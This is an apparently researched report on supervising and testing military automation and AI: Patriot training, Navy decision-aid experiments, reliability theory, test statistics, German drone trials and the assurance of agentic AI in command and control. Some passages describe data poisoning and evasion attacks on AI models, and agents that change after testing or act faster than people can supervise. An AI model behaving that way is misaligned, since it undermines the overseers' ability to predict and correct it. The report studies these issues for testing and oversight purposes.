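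Trainees also need honest information about the machine. Hawley and colleagues report a finding by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder that people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them what kind of errors it makes and why. The same researchers found that automation less than about 75 per cent reliable was worse than none. The aim is for crews to vary their trust with the situation, relying on the computer for a steep ballistic track but questioning its output on a slow contact near a returning patrol. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that humans were in the loop in both Patriot shootdowns but that automation contributed to their failure to understand the system. In the F/A-18 case, "in the loop" overstates the human's control, since the tactical director did not mean to fire.

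A novice needs at least 5,000 hours, or two years of full-time practice, to become an entry-level expert in this kind of skill, according to a rule of thumb that Hawley and colleagues take from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In 2006 a US Patriot officer could qualify to control engagements after about eight months, and an enlisted assistant after about nine. More than half of the assistant's 19-week course dealt with maintenance. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience for the equivalent post. The officer then had to pass regular practical examinations, and came off alert duty automatically after failing one. American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months.

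These comparisons show that the US Army's training was unusually short, but not that longer training prevents accidents. Hawley and colleagues do not compare error rates, and they say that neither benchmark is necessarily the right answer. Longer training also leaves soldiers less time to do the job. A soldier on a four-year enlistment who spent 31 months qualifying would have 17 months left.

By 2017 Hawley had become less confident that training could solve the problem. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thought it unreasonable in many respects to expect anyone to supervise one reliably.

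### The Army's attempt to retrain its crews

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory gave Vane two recommendations in October 2004. The Army should rethink the automation and the crew's role so that soldiers, rather than the computer, decided whether to fire. It should also reconsider how much expertise the job required. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions a month later.

Over the next three years the team wrote guidance on design and training, briefed a new commander at Fort Bliss, and helped evaluate the 2006 test of new Patriot software, in which an under-trained unit again committed simulated fratricides. Hawley adds that the Army's evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not fully prepare operators to use this software. The request to release the software still barely addressed the human problems.

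These problems survived so long partly because test planners classified soldiers' performance under "supportability", alongside things like maintenance, rather than as part of how well the system performed. When a crew made a mistake in a test, officials could call it a training issue for someone to fix later, and Hawley found that in most cases nobody did. He also faulted his own profession, concluding that human-factors specialists had kept assessing controls and displays as if crews still operated the weapon by hand.

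Hawley's team tested adaptive training most directly in a demonstration with the Air Defense School. They gave soldiers from an operational Patriot unit what psychologists call deliberate practice, which is repeated work on hard cases under an expert who corrects mistakes immediately. Hawley reported in 2011 that the results were positive, both in the soldiers' performance and in their response to the training, but he gave no figures. The Army then let units acquire the stand-alone training equipment used in the demonstration, but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

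Some changes lasted. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to the firing process, included incidents like those of 2003 in its courses, and taught trainees to question the system's identifications. But courses were not much longer, and routine reassignments still moved soldiers before they became proficient. In tests of later software, crews still made the same kinds of errors as in 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

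In a later study, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with eight as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked worst, averaging 6.9. Automation bias, or trusting the machine too much, ranked second from bottom, at 3.0. The warrant officers, who specialise in the system, worried about automation bias more than others did, and Drzymala and colleagues suspect that soldiers see the danger only once they know the system well. The low ranking could also mean that the Army had stopped its crews from trusting the machine too much. The groups were too small to show which explanation is right.

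The Army has kept working on the problem. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course that teaches decision-making and problem-solving to less experienced crews. Finding time for training is harder. In The War Zone's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff in 2025, calls Patriot "our most stressed force element". Only 14 of its 15 battalions were available, and one had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. Crews on long deployments learn a lot about the airspace they defend but have few weeks for supervised practice at unfamiliar problems.

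The record since 2004 is therefore weak evidence about whether adaptive training works. The Army changed the content of its courses but mostly kept their length, the teaching method and the pattern of postings, which were the parts Hawley's team thought mattered.

### The Navy's experiments after 1988

The Navy had faced a similar question 15 years earlier, after USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. It funded about nine years of experiments under a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Researchers built a laboratory version of an Aegis ship's combat information centre, the room where officers direct the ship in combat, and put teams through simulated encounters at linked workstations. For the first seven years they tested training and decision aids separately, and reported that each improved team performance. They then began to test the two together.

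In experiments on how overloaded teams share information, Entin and Serfaty (*Adaptive Team Coordination*, 1999) taught teams to recognise signs of stress in one another and adjust how they worked, for instance by passing on information before the leader asked for it. The trained teams improved on their earlier performance and did better than a control group.

Other researchers worked on the displays. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, first tested existing equipment, using tense peacekeeping scenarios close to shore, and found that it served even experienced officers poorly. Their prototype supported two ways officers reason: recognising a familiar pattern, and building an explanation that accounts for the evidence. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*,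 intended the prototype for any decision that was both urgent and ambiguous.

The baseline result is relevant to the argument over the Vincennes shootdown. If experienced officers struggle with a display, more experience is unlikely to fully solve the problem, and a navy that responded only with training would have left part of the cause in place.

Hawley and Mares drew lessons for the Army from the Navy's conclusions that good decisions depend on understanding the situation, that training should develop adaptive decision-making, and that ships should train whole teams as well as individuals. They also cite a 1995 Army aviation study by Grubb and colleagues, which found that training aircrews in coordination produced results equivalent to keeping the same crews together. An army that moves its soldiers every couple of years might find coordination training easier than changing its personnel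 system, though an aircrew's work differs from a missile crew's.

All of this evidence comes from simulators or training flights. It shows that teams can learn to perform better under pressure, but not how many mistaken launches the training has prevented at sea, or how long a ship's crew retains the lessons as sailors leave and are replaced.

### Reliable organisations and normal accidents

Some organisations run dangerous technology every day with very few accidents. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call these high-reliability organisations. Their examples include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. An American air traffic manager told Hawley and colleagues that 99.9 per cent reliability would not be good enough, because it would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day.

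Weick and Sutcliffe attribute the record to five habits. These organisations treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong with the system, and they distrust simple explanations. Their leaders stay in touch with front-line work. The organisations assume that errors will happen and train people to recover from them. In an emergency, they give authority to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. A Patriot unit with the first habit would have studied the close calls of 1991 instead of celebrating its success. A unit with the fifth would let a junior operator who doubted a track stop a senior officer from firing.

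The sociologist Charles Perrow gave reasons to doubt that good habits are enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that complexity and tight coupling together make a technology dangerous. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

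He also thought that the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central rules that people follow without delay. No organisation can fully do both, yet a Patriot crew needs to question odd tracks and also fire within seconds.

The loss of the F/A-18 closely fits Perrow's account. A false track, the automatic mode and the standby rule combined in a way nobody had planned, and the standby rule was itself a safeguard.

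Hawley uses both theories. He calls Patriot's mistakes normal accidents and says that Patriot units have never qualified as high-reliability organisations, but he still recommends the habits of such organisations. These positions are consistent if the habits make accidents rarer without eliminating them. As a practical difficulty, he notes that nuclear submariners and air traffic controllers had to build their own subcultures, sometimes in conflict with their larger organisations. A Patriot battalion that refused to let the Army's personnel office move its best operators would be attempting something similar.

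Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 report, drew a more pessimistic conclusion for autonomous weapons in *Army of None* (2018). High-reliability organisations depend on people who notice that something is odd and improvise. A weapon that selects its own targets removes those people when they would be most useful, and every copy shares any flaw in its software. The organisation can still test the weapon beforehand and limit where and for how long it operates, but it can't adapt in the middle of an engagement unless someone can still intervene.

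High-reliability organisations also practise the real task often, while air defenders rarely can. An air traffic controller handles aircraft on every shift and learns quickly from a close call. American Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war. Simulators can supply more cases, but only of the kinds that someone thought to include. Reliability also may not spread far beyond the people who practise it. Carrier flight decks are a standard example of a high-reliability organisation, but in 2024 a cruiser that had spent little time with its carrier shot down one of that carrier's jets.

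### Training people to use AI decision support

Patriot crews at least work on one weapon, with a school and a certification system, while Maven has tens of thousands of users in many different jobs. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to establish training, doctrine and procedures for autonomous weapons (quoted in CNAS 2023). Decision-support software appears to fall outside that directive, so its users depend more on what their own command or service provides.

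Training in the United States includes exercises with Maven such as Scarlet Dragon. The Department of War also offered free training to all its staff when it opened its general-purpose AI platform in December 2025. Britain's Ministry of Defence set a broader requirement in *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), its principles for military AI, which say that personnel must understand the AI systems they work with to a degree appropriate to their role. This addresses something close to what Patriot soldiers ranked as their greatest problem, but it leaves each service to decide how much understanding is enough and how to test for it.

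Many people in the field want more work on doctrine and training. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* warns that using AI could become dangerous unless commanders and staffs can challenge its outputs, recognise how it fails and keep fighting when it degrades. Scale AI sells AI to the military, so it has an interest in smooth adoption, but these skills are close to what Hawley wanted for Patriot crews. The paper proposes connecting training to existing trials, including the Army's Project Convergence and an Air Force series on human-machine teaming, and running those trials under jamming, deception and cyberattack. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, calls for revised doctrine and a review of Directive 3000.09 every two to three years.

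The existence of courses, principles and exercises does not show whether users catch more errors. A direct test would give trained and untrained analysts the same targets, including some deliberately wrong ones, and repeat the exercise months later to see whether any difference lasted. It would also have to count the correct targets that each group rejected or reached too late, because training that made analysts suspicious of everything would catch errors but also cause the losses shown in the lower rows of the table.

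Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that forces should train users to question AI, because novices tend to overestimate both their own ability and the machine's. Her evidence is indirect and comes from a wargame that put players on the brink of nuclear war and gave them a new cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system. Players learned from the rules that the weapon's effects were uncertain, but many ignored the uncertainty and used it. Those who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most likely to do so.

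The game involved a cyber weapon, not AI, and its players already differed in knowledge, so it can't show what a training course would achieve. But the more cautious players knew more about nuclear strategy, not necessarily about cyber weapons, which suggests that the useful knowledge may not be about the tool. If the same holds for targeting, an analyst who knows how launcher crews usually move and hide will be harder to mislead than one who has only learned the software.

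## What can testing show before a system is fielded?

Instructors can warn a crew only about weaknesses that somebody has found. Testers look for those weaknesses by collecting evidence of how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging that behavior against stated criteria. They can find many faults this way and rule out frequent failures. Ruling out rare failures takes far more trials, and an enemy can create conditions that no tester thought of.

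### The stages of testing

Testers begin with components and end with the whole system in its users' hands. In the United States, an attack drone that recognises armoured vehicles would go through roughly these stages:

| Stage | Question | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Component checks | Does the trained model recognise vehicles in images it has never seen? | The developer, then government testers with images of their own |
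| Simulation | How does the whole drone behave in many situations, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage? | Developers and test organisations |
| Developmental testing | Does the drone meet its specification, and where does it break? | Government test teams, working with the developer |
| Operational testing | Can ordinary soldiers carry out their mission with it in realistic conditions? | An operational test agency; a Pentagon director oversees selected programmes |
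| Monitoring in service | Does it still work as the software, the enemy and the surroundings change? | The programme manager, test organisations and the units that use it |

Verification means checking that a drone meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification suits the real task. A drone that recognises 95 per cent of tanks in clear weather might meet its specification and still be useless to a brigade that fights in fog.

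The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set, tune it with another, and share a third with testers so that both groups measure the model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set to themselves. It shares no examples with the other three, and some of its examples are unlike anything in the training set. If the developers could see this set, they could adjust the model until it passed, and the score would no longer predict how the model handles new data.

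The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can change the output unpredictably, and some models have billions of parameters with no clear meaning. The guidebook recommends also using formal methods, which prove mathematically that software obeys a stated rule. Such a proof could establish that the drone never arms its warhead outside a set zone, as long as its position reading is right. Nobody can prove in the same way that the drone recognises tanks, because a tank can't be defined in terms of pixels.

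Operational testing uses ordinary military users, who notice things engineers may miss, in conditions as close to real use as possible. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which Army scouts flew small drones in the Mojave Desert and learned about weight, reliability and the desert as well as what the drones could do. The Pentagon manual also tells testers to examine whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, a test on which the Patriot crews of 2003 would probably have done badly.

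Passing one stage of testing doesn't show that a system would pass the next. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) describes an uncrewed combat aircraft firing an air-to-air missile in secluded airspace, as one step in a phased programme. The shot is good evidence that the aircraft can launch a missile, but not that the aircraft and its human supervisors would pick the right target in airspace as crowded as Iraq's was in 2003.

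### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the drone's buyers will tolerate one failure in 100 flights. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, testers need enough clean flights to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For one failure in 100 the answer is 299 flights, and for one in 1,000 it is 2,995. The requirement is roughly 3 divided by p, so a tenfold improvement in safety takes about ten times as many flights to demonstrate. All of them must also succeed. If the drone fails once, the 299 flights become 473.

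Air defence needs much lower error rates than these. To keep wrong shots to one in a hundred in Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries could have shot down only about one friendly aircraft in 450,000 flights. Demonstrating that rate would take about 1.35 million friendly flights past a battery without a shootdown, more than thirty times as many as the coalition flew in the 30 days of fighting.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and a large number of results can come from only a few independent trials. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes DASH 2, a 2025 experiment with planning software in which two vendors' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but to only about 20 problems. If a program interpreted one problem incorrectly, about 300 of its solutions could be wrong for the same reason.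 Its results are therefore closer to 20 trials than to 6,000, and 20 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent.

Trials must also match the conditions of real use. The drone might, for example, fail once in 1,000 flights normally but once in ten under jamming. If testers jam only one flight in a hundred, because jamming disturbs everyone else on the range, the failure rate in testing will be about 0.2 per cent. At that rate, the drone would more likely than not complete 299 flights without a failure. In a war where the enemy jams 60 per cent of flights, the same drone would fail about six times in a hundred, solely because jamming is more frequent.

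### Conditions nobody tested

Testers knew about the condition in the jamming example, but Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, describes one that they apparently missed. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications when they reached the international date line. No number of flights over the continental United States would have exposed the fault. It was in conventional software, which engineers can at least read line by line.

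Learned software adds the problem of brittleness, a rapid drop in performance outside the conditions of the training data. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that a change a person would think irrelevant can cause this drop. They also describe how testing can make the problem worse. A developer trains a weapon on data from many climates but tests it only in temperate Europe, adjusting the model after each disappointing trial. The adjustments gradually fit the model to Europe, so its results there keep improving while its performance declines in places that were in its training data but never in its field tests.

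An enemy will look for such gaps. The Pentagon manual requires survivability and lethality testing to include attacks on the AI itself. These include data poisoning, in which an enemy plants misleading examples in the data a developer uses, and evasion, in which an enemy fools the finished model with something like a decoy or an unusual paint pattern. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, proposes dedicated red teams, groups whose job is to fool the system before an enemy does. He works for the vendor Scale AI, but the proposal would still benefit users, who can learn from each successful trick what to watch for.

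However, a red team that fails to fool the drone hasn't established a failure rate. Enemies don't pick tricks at random, and once one works they can repeat it against every drone that runs the same software. Some cases, like that of the coalition partner with Russian tanks, also can't be settled from the image. Callahan imagines a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. He wants systems tested on thousands of such ambiguous cases. These tests would mainly show whether the software reports that it is unsure.

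### Covering many conditions with few trials

Suppose that weather, light, terrain, camouflage and jamming all affect the drone, and that each has three levels, such as clear sky, rain and snow for weather. That makes 3⁵, or 243, combinations. One flight in each would reveal very little about how often the drone fails there. Showing a failure rate below one in 100 in every combination would take 299 flights without a failure in each, or 72,657 in total. Adding a sixth condition with three levels would triple that number.

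Testers can do much better if they assume that most faults depend on only one or two conditions. Five conditions make ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 90 combinations to cover, such as snow with netting or night with strong jamming. Each flight covers ten of them, and eleven well-chosen flights can cover all 90. Any fault that appears whenever two particular levels coincide will then show up at least once. This is a small example of combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the Pentagon manual. The eleven flights can still miss a fault that needs snow, netting and dusk together, or one that appears only intermittently.

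Designed experiments measure how much each condition matters. Testers change several conditions at once according to a balanced plan, rather than one at a time. A standard plan for the five conditions uses 27 flights, with nine at each level of every condition. The nine night flights and the nine day flights have the same mix of weather, terrain and the other conditions, so testers can attribute a difference between them to the light. Every flight contributes to all five comparisons. But the plan can't separate every effect. If darkness matters only in snow, for example, 27 flights may not be enough to distinguish that from some other cause.

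These methods make the search for faults efficient, but the formula for rare failures still applies. A system that completes 27 flights without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 10 per cent.

### What a simulator must itself prove

A simulator can run all 243 combinations thousands of times overnight, and a simulated drone crash hurts nobody. Its results are reliable only if it resembles the real world closely enough, so the simulator needs testing too. Its builders must verify that the program does what they specified and validate it by comparing its results with real events. An official then accredits it, which means accepting it for a stated purpose. A simulator accredited for studying fuel use may be worthless for studying target recognition.

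The most convincing way to validate a simulator is to test its predictions. Engineers simulate conditions that nobody has flown in, record the predicted results, and then fly the drone in those conditions. If the live flights match the predictions across a varied sample of conditions, testers have grounds to trust the simulator for similar ones. They have much weaker grounds to trust it about rare events, since a few dozen live flights will include hardly any. If a million simulated flights all use the same model of an enemy jammer, their results all depend on the same guess about how the jammer behaves.

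The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, ran into a different problem with software that flies dogfights. In simulation, the program easily beat a human pilot. The agency then put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. According to Josh Wallin, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, many of the new manoeuvres that had excited the developers made the pilots shut it off at once. The simulator may have represented the aircraft well, but it did not include a person on board who could end the flight.

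### What recent trials have found

Two German attack drones, Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus, have an unusually public test history, although much of it comes from leaks. Both are loitering munitions, which fly to an area, find a target and crash into it.

In October 2025 the German army secretly compared the HX-2 and Virtus drones at its Munster training area. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, relays press reports that the HX-2 hit with all 17 launches while the Virtus missed twice. By the formula, 17 hits without a miss show a failure rate below about 16 per cent, which is a good start but far from showing a rate below one in 100. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Virtus also missed both targets at a British exercise in Kenya, and one of the two drones caught fire on impact after a battery fault.

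The Virtus's results were far better in December. DroneXL (2026) reports that General Carsten Breuer, the head of Germany's armed forces, credited both drones with hit rates above 90 per cent in new tests, and Germany later ordered both. A drone that hits nine times in ten would miss all four shots in only about one of every 10,000 sets of four, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the October result. Stark may have fixed the drone in the meantime, or the December tests may have been easier, but the published figures don't show which.

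The HX-2, by contrast, did worse at the front than in Munster. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* cites a Ukrainian document that records hits in five cases out of 14. Chance is an equally poor explanation for this difference. If the drone had the same hit rate in both places, all nine misses would fall among the Ukrainian flights only about once in 10,000 times.

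Accounts of the cause differ. Militarnyi lists unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls. It also says that only a quarter of the drones took off in one set of front-line tests, reportedly because of the catapult. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames Russian jamming, which could also explain some of the bad video. Helsing disputes the high failure rate on take-off and cites hit rates near 100 per cent in German, British and Kenyan trials.

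If the Ukrainian account is even roughly right, most of these faults lie outside the part of the drone that recognises targets. Only tests of the whole system, with the people who must use it, could have revealed a bad catapult. A perfect score on withheld images would not have done so, and neither would a simulator that starts each run with the drone already in the air.

The HX-2 did better in a US Army exercise in Lithuania in May 2026. UNITED24 Media, citing Axios, reports that 17 drones scored 15 hits and two near misses, and that soldiers told the Army's chief technology officer the HX-2 could fly under jamming. A sample this small is still compatible with a failure rate as high as one in three. Helsing's hardware and software engineers were also there "in force", and a unit at war may not have them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) addresses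 this problem for cybersecurity tests, where a realistic environment may have to include the maintainers, help desks, training and documents that users will have.

Planning software is much cheaper to test than drones, but the results can be harder to judge. In DASH 3, a later experiment in the Air Force series, the best program's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time, and the programs needed less than a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of several programs against typical human performance, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this result with earlier tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

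In one case in DASH 2, one of those earlier tests, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. It is encouraging that the fault was easy to fix, but the vendor had not found it before the experiment. The Air Force's press release was enthusiastic, but The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes that Major General Robert Claude was more cautious at a conference days later. He told reporters that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The vendors had only two weeks to write their programs, so DASH 2 is better evidence of what can be built in that time than of how a finished product would perform.

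### Updates and old results

The swing in the Virtus's results between October and December also shows how soon a test can go out of date, since every result comes from a particular version of a system. Kutielieva and Balachuk (2026), in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, report that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the HX-2 model in Ukraine lacked some of the components meant to give it autonomous control. If so, those flights provide little evidence of how well a complete drone would steer itself.

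Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told the same audience as Wallin that older military software received a block of upgrades every couple of years, which left time for developmental and operational tests. AI updates may come within hours or days. At ten flights a day, testers would need a month to complete the 299 flights in the formula, and a developer who updates the model weekly would change it four times in that month.

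Delaying updates is risky too, because the enemy changes its jamming and camouflage in the meantime. Testers therefore need a way to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. A new catapult doesn't affect how the drone recognises tanks, so the earlier image tests remain valid. A retrained model could recognise tanks better in snow and worse at dusk, and testers can't predict such effects from the change alone. The Pentagon manual warns that even repeated training on identical data may produce different models.

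Regression testing, which automatically reruns all the recorded cases, can catch many such losses within hours, but it can't show how the new model handles situations that nobody has recorded. Each rerun also gives developers another hint about the test set's contents, so testers must keep adding new cases. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists continuous testing and certification by task among its methods. If officials certify the drone separately for attacking vehicles in open country and in towns, they can withdraw one approval after an update without grounding the drone.

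Under the manual, programme managers should set criteria in advance for when a fielded system must return to testing. Testers should support alerts, shut-off mechanisms and a way to revert to an earlier version. They should also watch for data drift, which occurs when inputs in the field no longer resemble the training data. The US National Academies had already urged the Air Force to test AI throughout its life rather than in separate developmental and operational phases.

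Shanahan suggested that in wartime, specially qualified people could oversee some of this testing in combat units. This would shorten the delay. But a unit that badly wants a new version would then judge whether it is good enough, which the independence of operational testers is meant to prevent. The manual also doesn't yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a goal), and many AI agents rely on one or both.

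### Involving testers and users earlier

Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) mostly proposes changes to what happens before formal testing begins. Errors cost least to fix early in development, and by the time of an operational test the developer may have built years of work on a bad assumption. If test pilots had sat with the developers of the dogfighting software from the start, for example, they could have said which manoeuvres they would never tolerate. The study therefore recommends placing operators with developers early and making systems explain their behaviour to those operators.

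It also finds that technical measures may not match success in the field. A model's accuracy might rise by two points because it got better at easy targets, while the soldiers' mission depends on hard ones. Wallin wants developers, testers and operators to keep revising the measures together as the mission changes. He also asks for testable versions of the Pentagon's ethical principles, since a tester can't measure a word like "equitable" until somebody translates it into a performance requirement.

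Other recommendations concern the information and tools that testers get. Contracts should require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't miss "hidden AI". The Pentagon should identify systems that need special attention by their characteristics, rather than argue over a definition of AI. It should also supply validated simulators so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. Shared simulators would save money and make results comparable, but an error in one, such as a mistaken model of a jammer, could affect every programme at once, which would justify checking them more strictly than a programme's private tools.

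The study also proposes loosening some test safety rules for uncrewed systems, because a crash doesn't kill a pilot. This would allow more flights, which are valuable given the arithmetic above. People on the ground would still need protection, as the Virtus that burned in Kenya shows.

Wallin argues against applying the strictest testing process to every system. A program that handles personnel forms needs different tests from a weapon, and he worries that treating them alike would slow both. He is less confident about systems that work together. CNAS (2025), a follow-up study, examines how autonomous systems affect one another. Ten types of drone make 45 possible pairs, and testing each type alone doesn't show how any of those pairs behaves together.

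### Combat as a test ground

In Ukraine, soldiers and manufacturers do much of their testing at the front. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) follows a crew flying the HX-2 near Pokrovsk. The crew has a support chat with Helsing and expects the company's staff to visit. The unit's senior sergeant says that an earlier Helsing drone, the HF-1, also did badly at first. The company responded to complaints, and the HF-1 has since hit more than half its targets in that area. The crews were also gaining experience, so the company's changes may not explain all of the improvement, but a peacetime programme could easily have taken years to get that far.

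Front-line flights also come close to meeting one of the formula's assumptions, since real enemies are doing the jamming, but their records are much less tidy than those of a planned trial. On the day of DW's visit, the HX-2's motor failed to start. On a second try the drone took off, but cloud made navigation difficult and the crew gave up. On the next deployment, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck. Depending on what is counted, an accurate hit rate for these events could be 100 per cent of completed attacks, 50 per cent of flights, or at most 33 per cent of launch attempts.

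The crew had also chosen the day for its weather, which makes sense for soldiers but skews the figures. Suppose a drone hits 80 per cent of its targets on clear days and 30 per cent on cloudy ones, and 60 per cent of days are cloudy. A crew that flies only in clear weather will report a hit rate of 80 per cent, but a commander who orders it to fly every day will get 50 per cent. Secrecy makes such problems hard to correct. The soldiers would not tell DW about several of the drone's shortcomings, and Helsing did not answer a question about its hit rate. The company said that the HX-2 had not flown enough at the front for a fundamental assessment.

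Failures at the front also hurt people. DW's crew worked beside a detector that warned of Russian drones overhead, and every failed launch kept them exposed for longer. Civilians nearby have no say in whether a weapon is ready. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to companies citing use in Gaza to sell AI weapons as "battle-tested" when the public can't see the evaluations. It argues for a moratorium on military AI until there is rigorous evidence of safety. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments unsure of what their AI can do may seek out conflicts to test it in.

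Ukraine did not seek its war, and delaying weapons for fuller testing would also lead to Ukrainian deaths. This is a strong reason to accept drones that sometimes fail to launch or miss a truck, but a weaker one to accept a system that might mistake civilians for soldiers, because the people put at risk are not the ones who gain from faster fielding. Other countries have less of an excuse to skip their own tests, and Ukraine's experience can't replace those tests. Germany, for example, is buying loitering munitions for its brigade in Lithuania, where the terrain, the crews and eventually the jamming will differ from those at Pokrovsk.

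## Can AI agents be tested for command and control?

Command and control means directing forces by setting an aim, assigning units to it, and changing those assignments as events unfold. On 25 June 2026, the US military announced Agent Network, a set of targeting agents that is meant to do part of this work by finding options for commanders. The Department of War's digital and AI office runs it with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir is a contractor, as is Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates agents.

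The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding, and also "aggressive timelines". It does not name a test, a pass mark or a body to judge the results. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence official outside the project said that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

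### How good evidence can fail

An assurance case sets out the grounds for trusting a system. It consists of a claim that the system is acceptable, evidence for that claim, and an argument connecting the two. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) hold that agents weaken the argument more than the claim or the evidence.

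Suppose an army wants an agent to tell a brigade which fuel depots can supply a convoy. The claim is that fewer than one answer in 100 will be wrong. The evidence is that the agent answers all 299 test questions correctly, the minimum number required by the formula for rare failures. The argument is that the test results apply to the brigade because it will use the same agent, with the same sources, in similar conditions.

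A month into an operation, the agent has started using a partner army's supply feed because it covers depots that the other sources miss. The feed runs twelve hours late. The agent has also stored a note that one depot floods after rain, which it inferred from a single delayed delivery. Nobody has changed the software, and the 299 test results are still correct, but they describe an agent with eight sources and an empty memory. The brigade's agent now has nine sources and a month of notes, so another thousand tests of the original agent would not show how the current one will perform.

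An AI agent can change after testing without anyone deciding that it should. Other weapons can also differ from the version that testers saw, as the HX-2 drones in Ukraine reportedly did, but in that case somebody had built a different drone.

### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice only if the document explained what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, counting only assumptions that its description stated or directly implied. They used about a dozen interviews with testers, procurement staff and other specialists to help interpret the results.

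They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups:

| Group | What testers assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | An agent composes new sequences of actions to reach a goal |
| | They know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to query |
| | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | It can gain tools and other agents after approval |
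| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step feeds the next, so early differences can grow |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour under unchanged software |
| | The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send one another messages that no specification fixed in advance |
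| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | It adapts and delegates, often faster than a person can follow |

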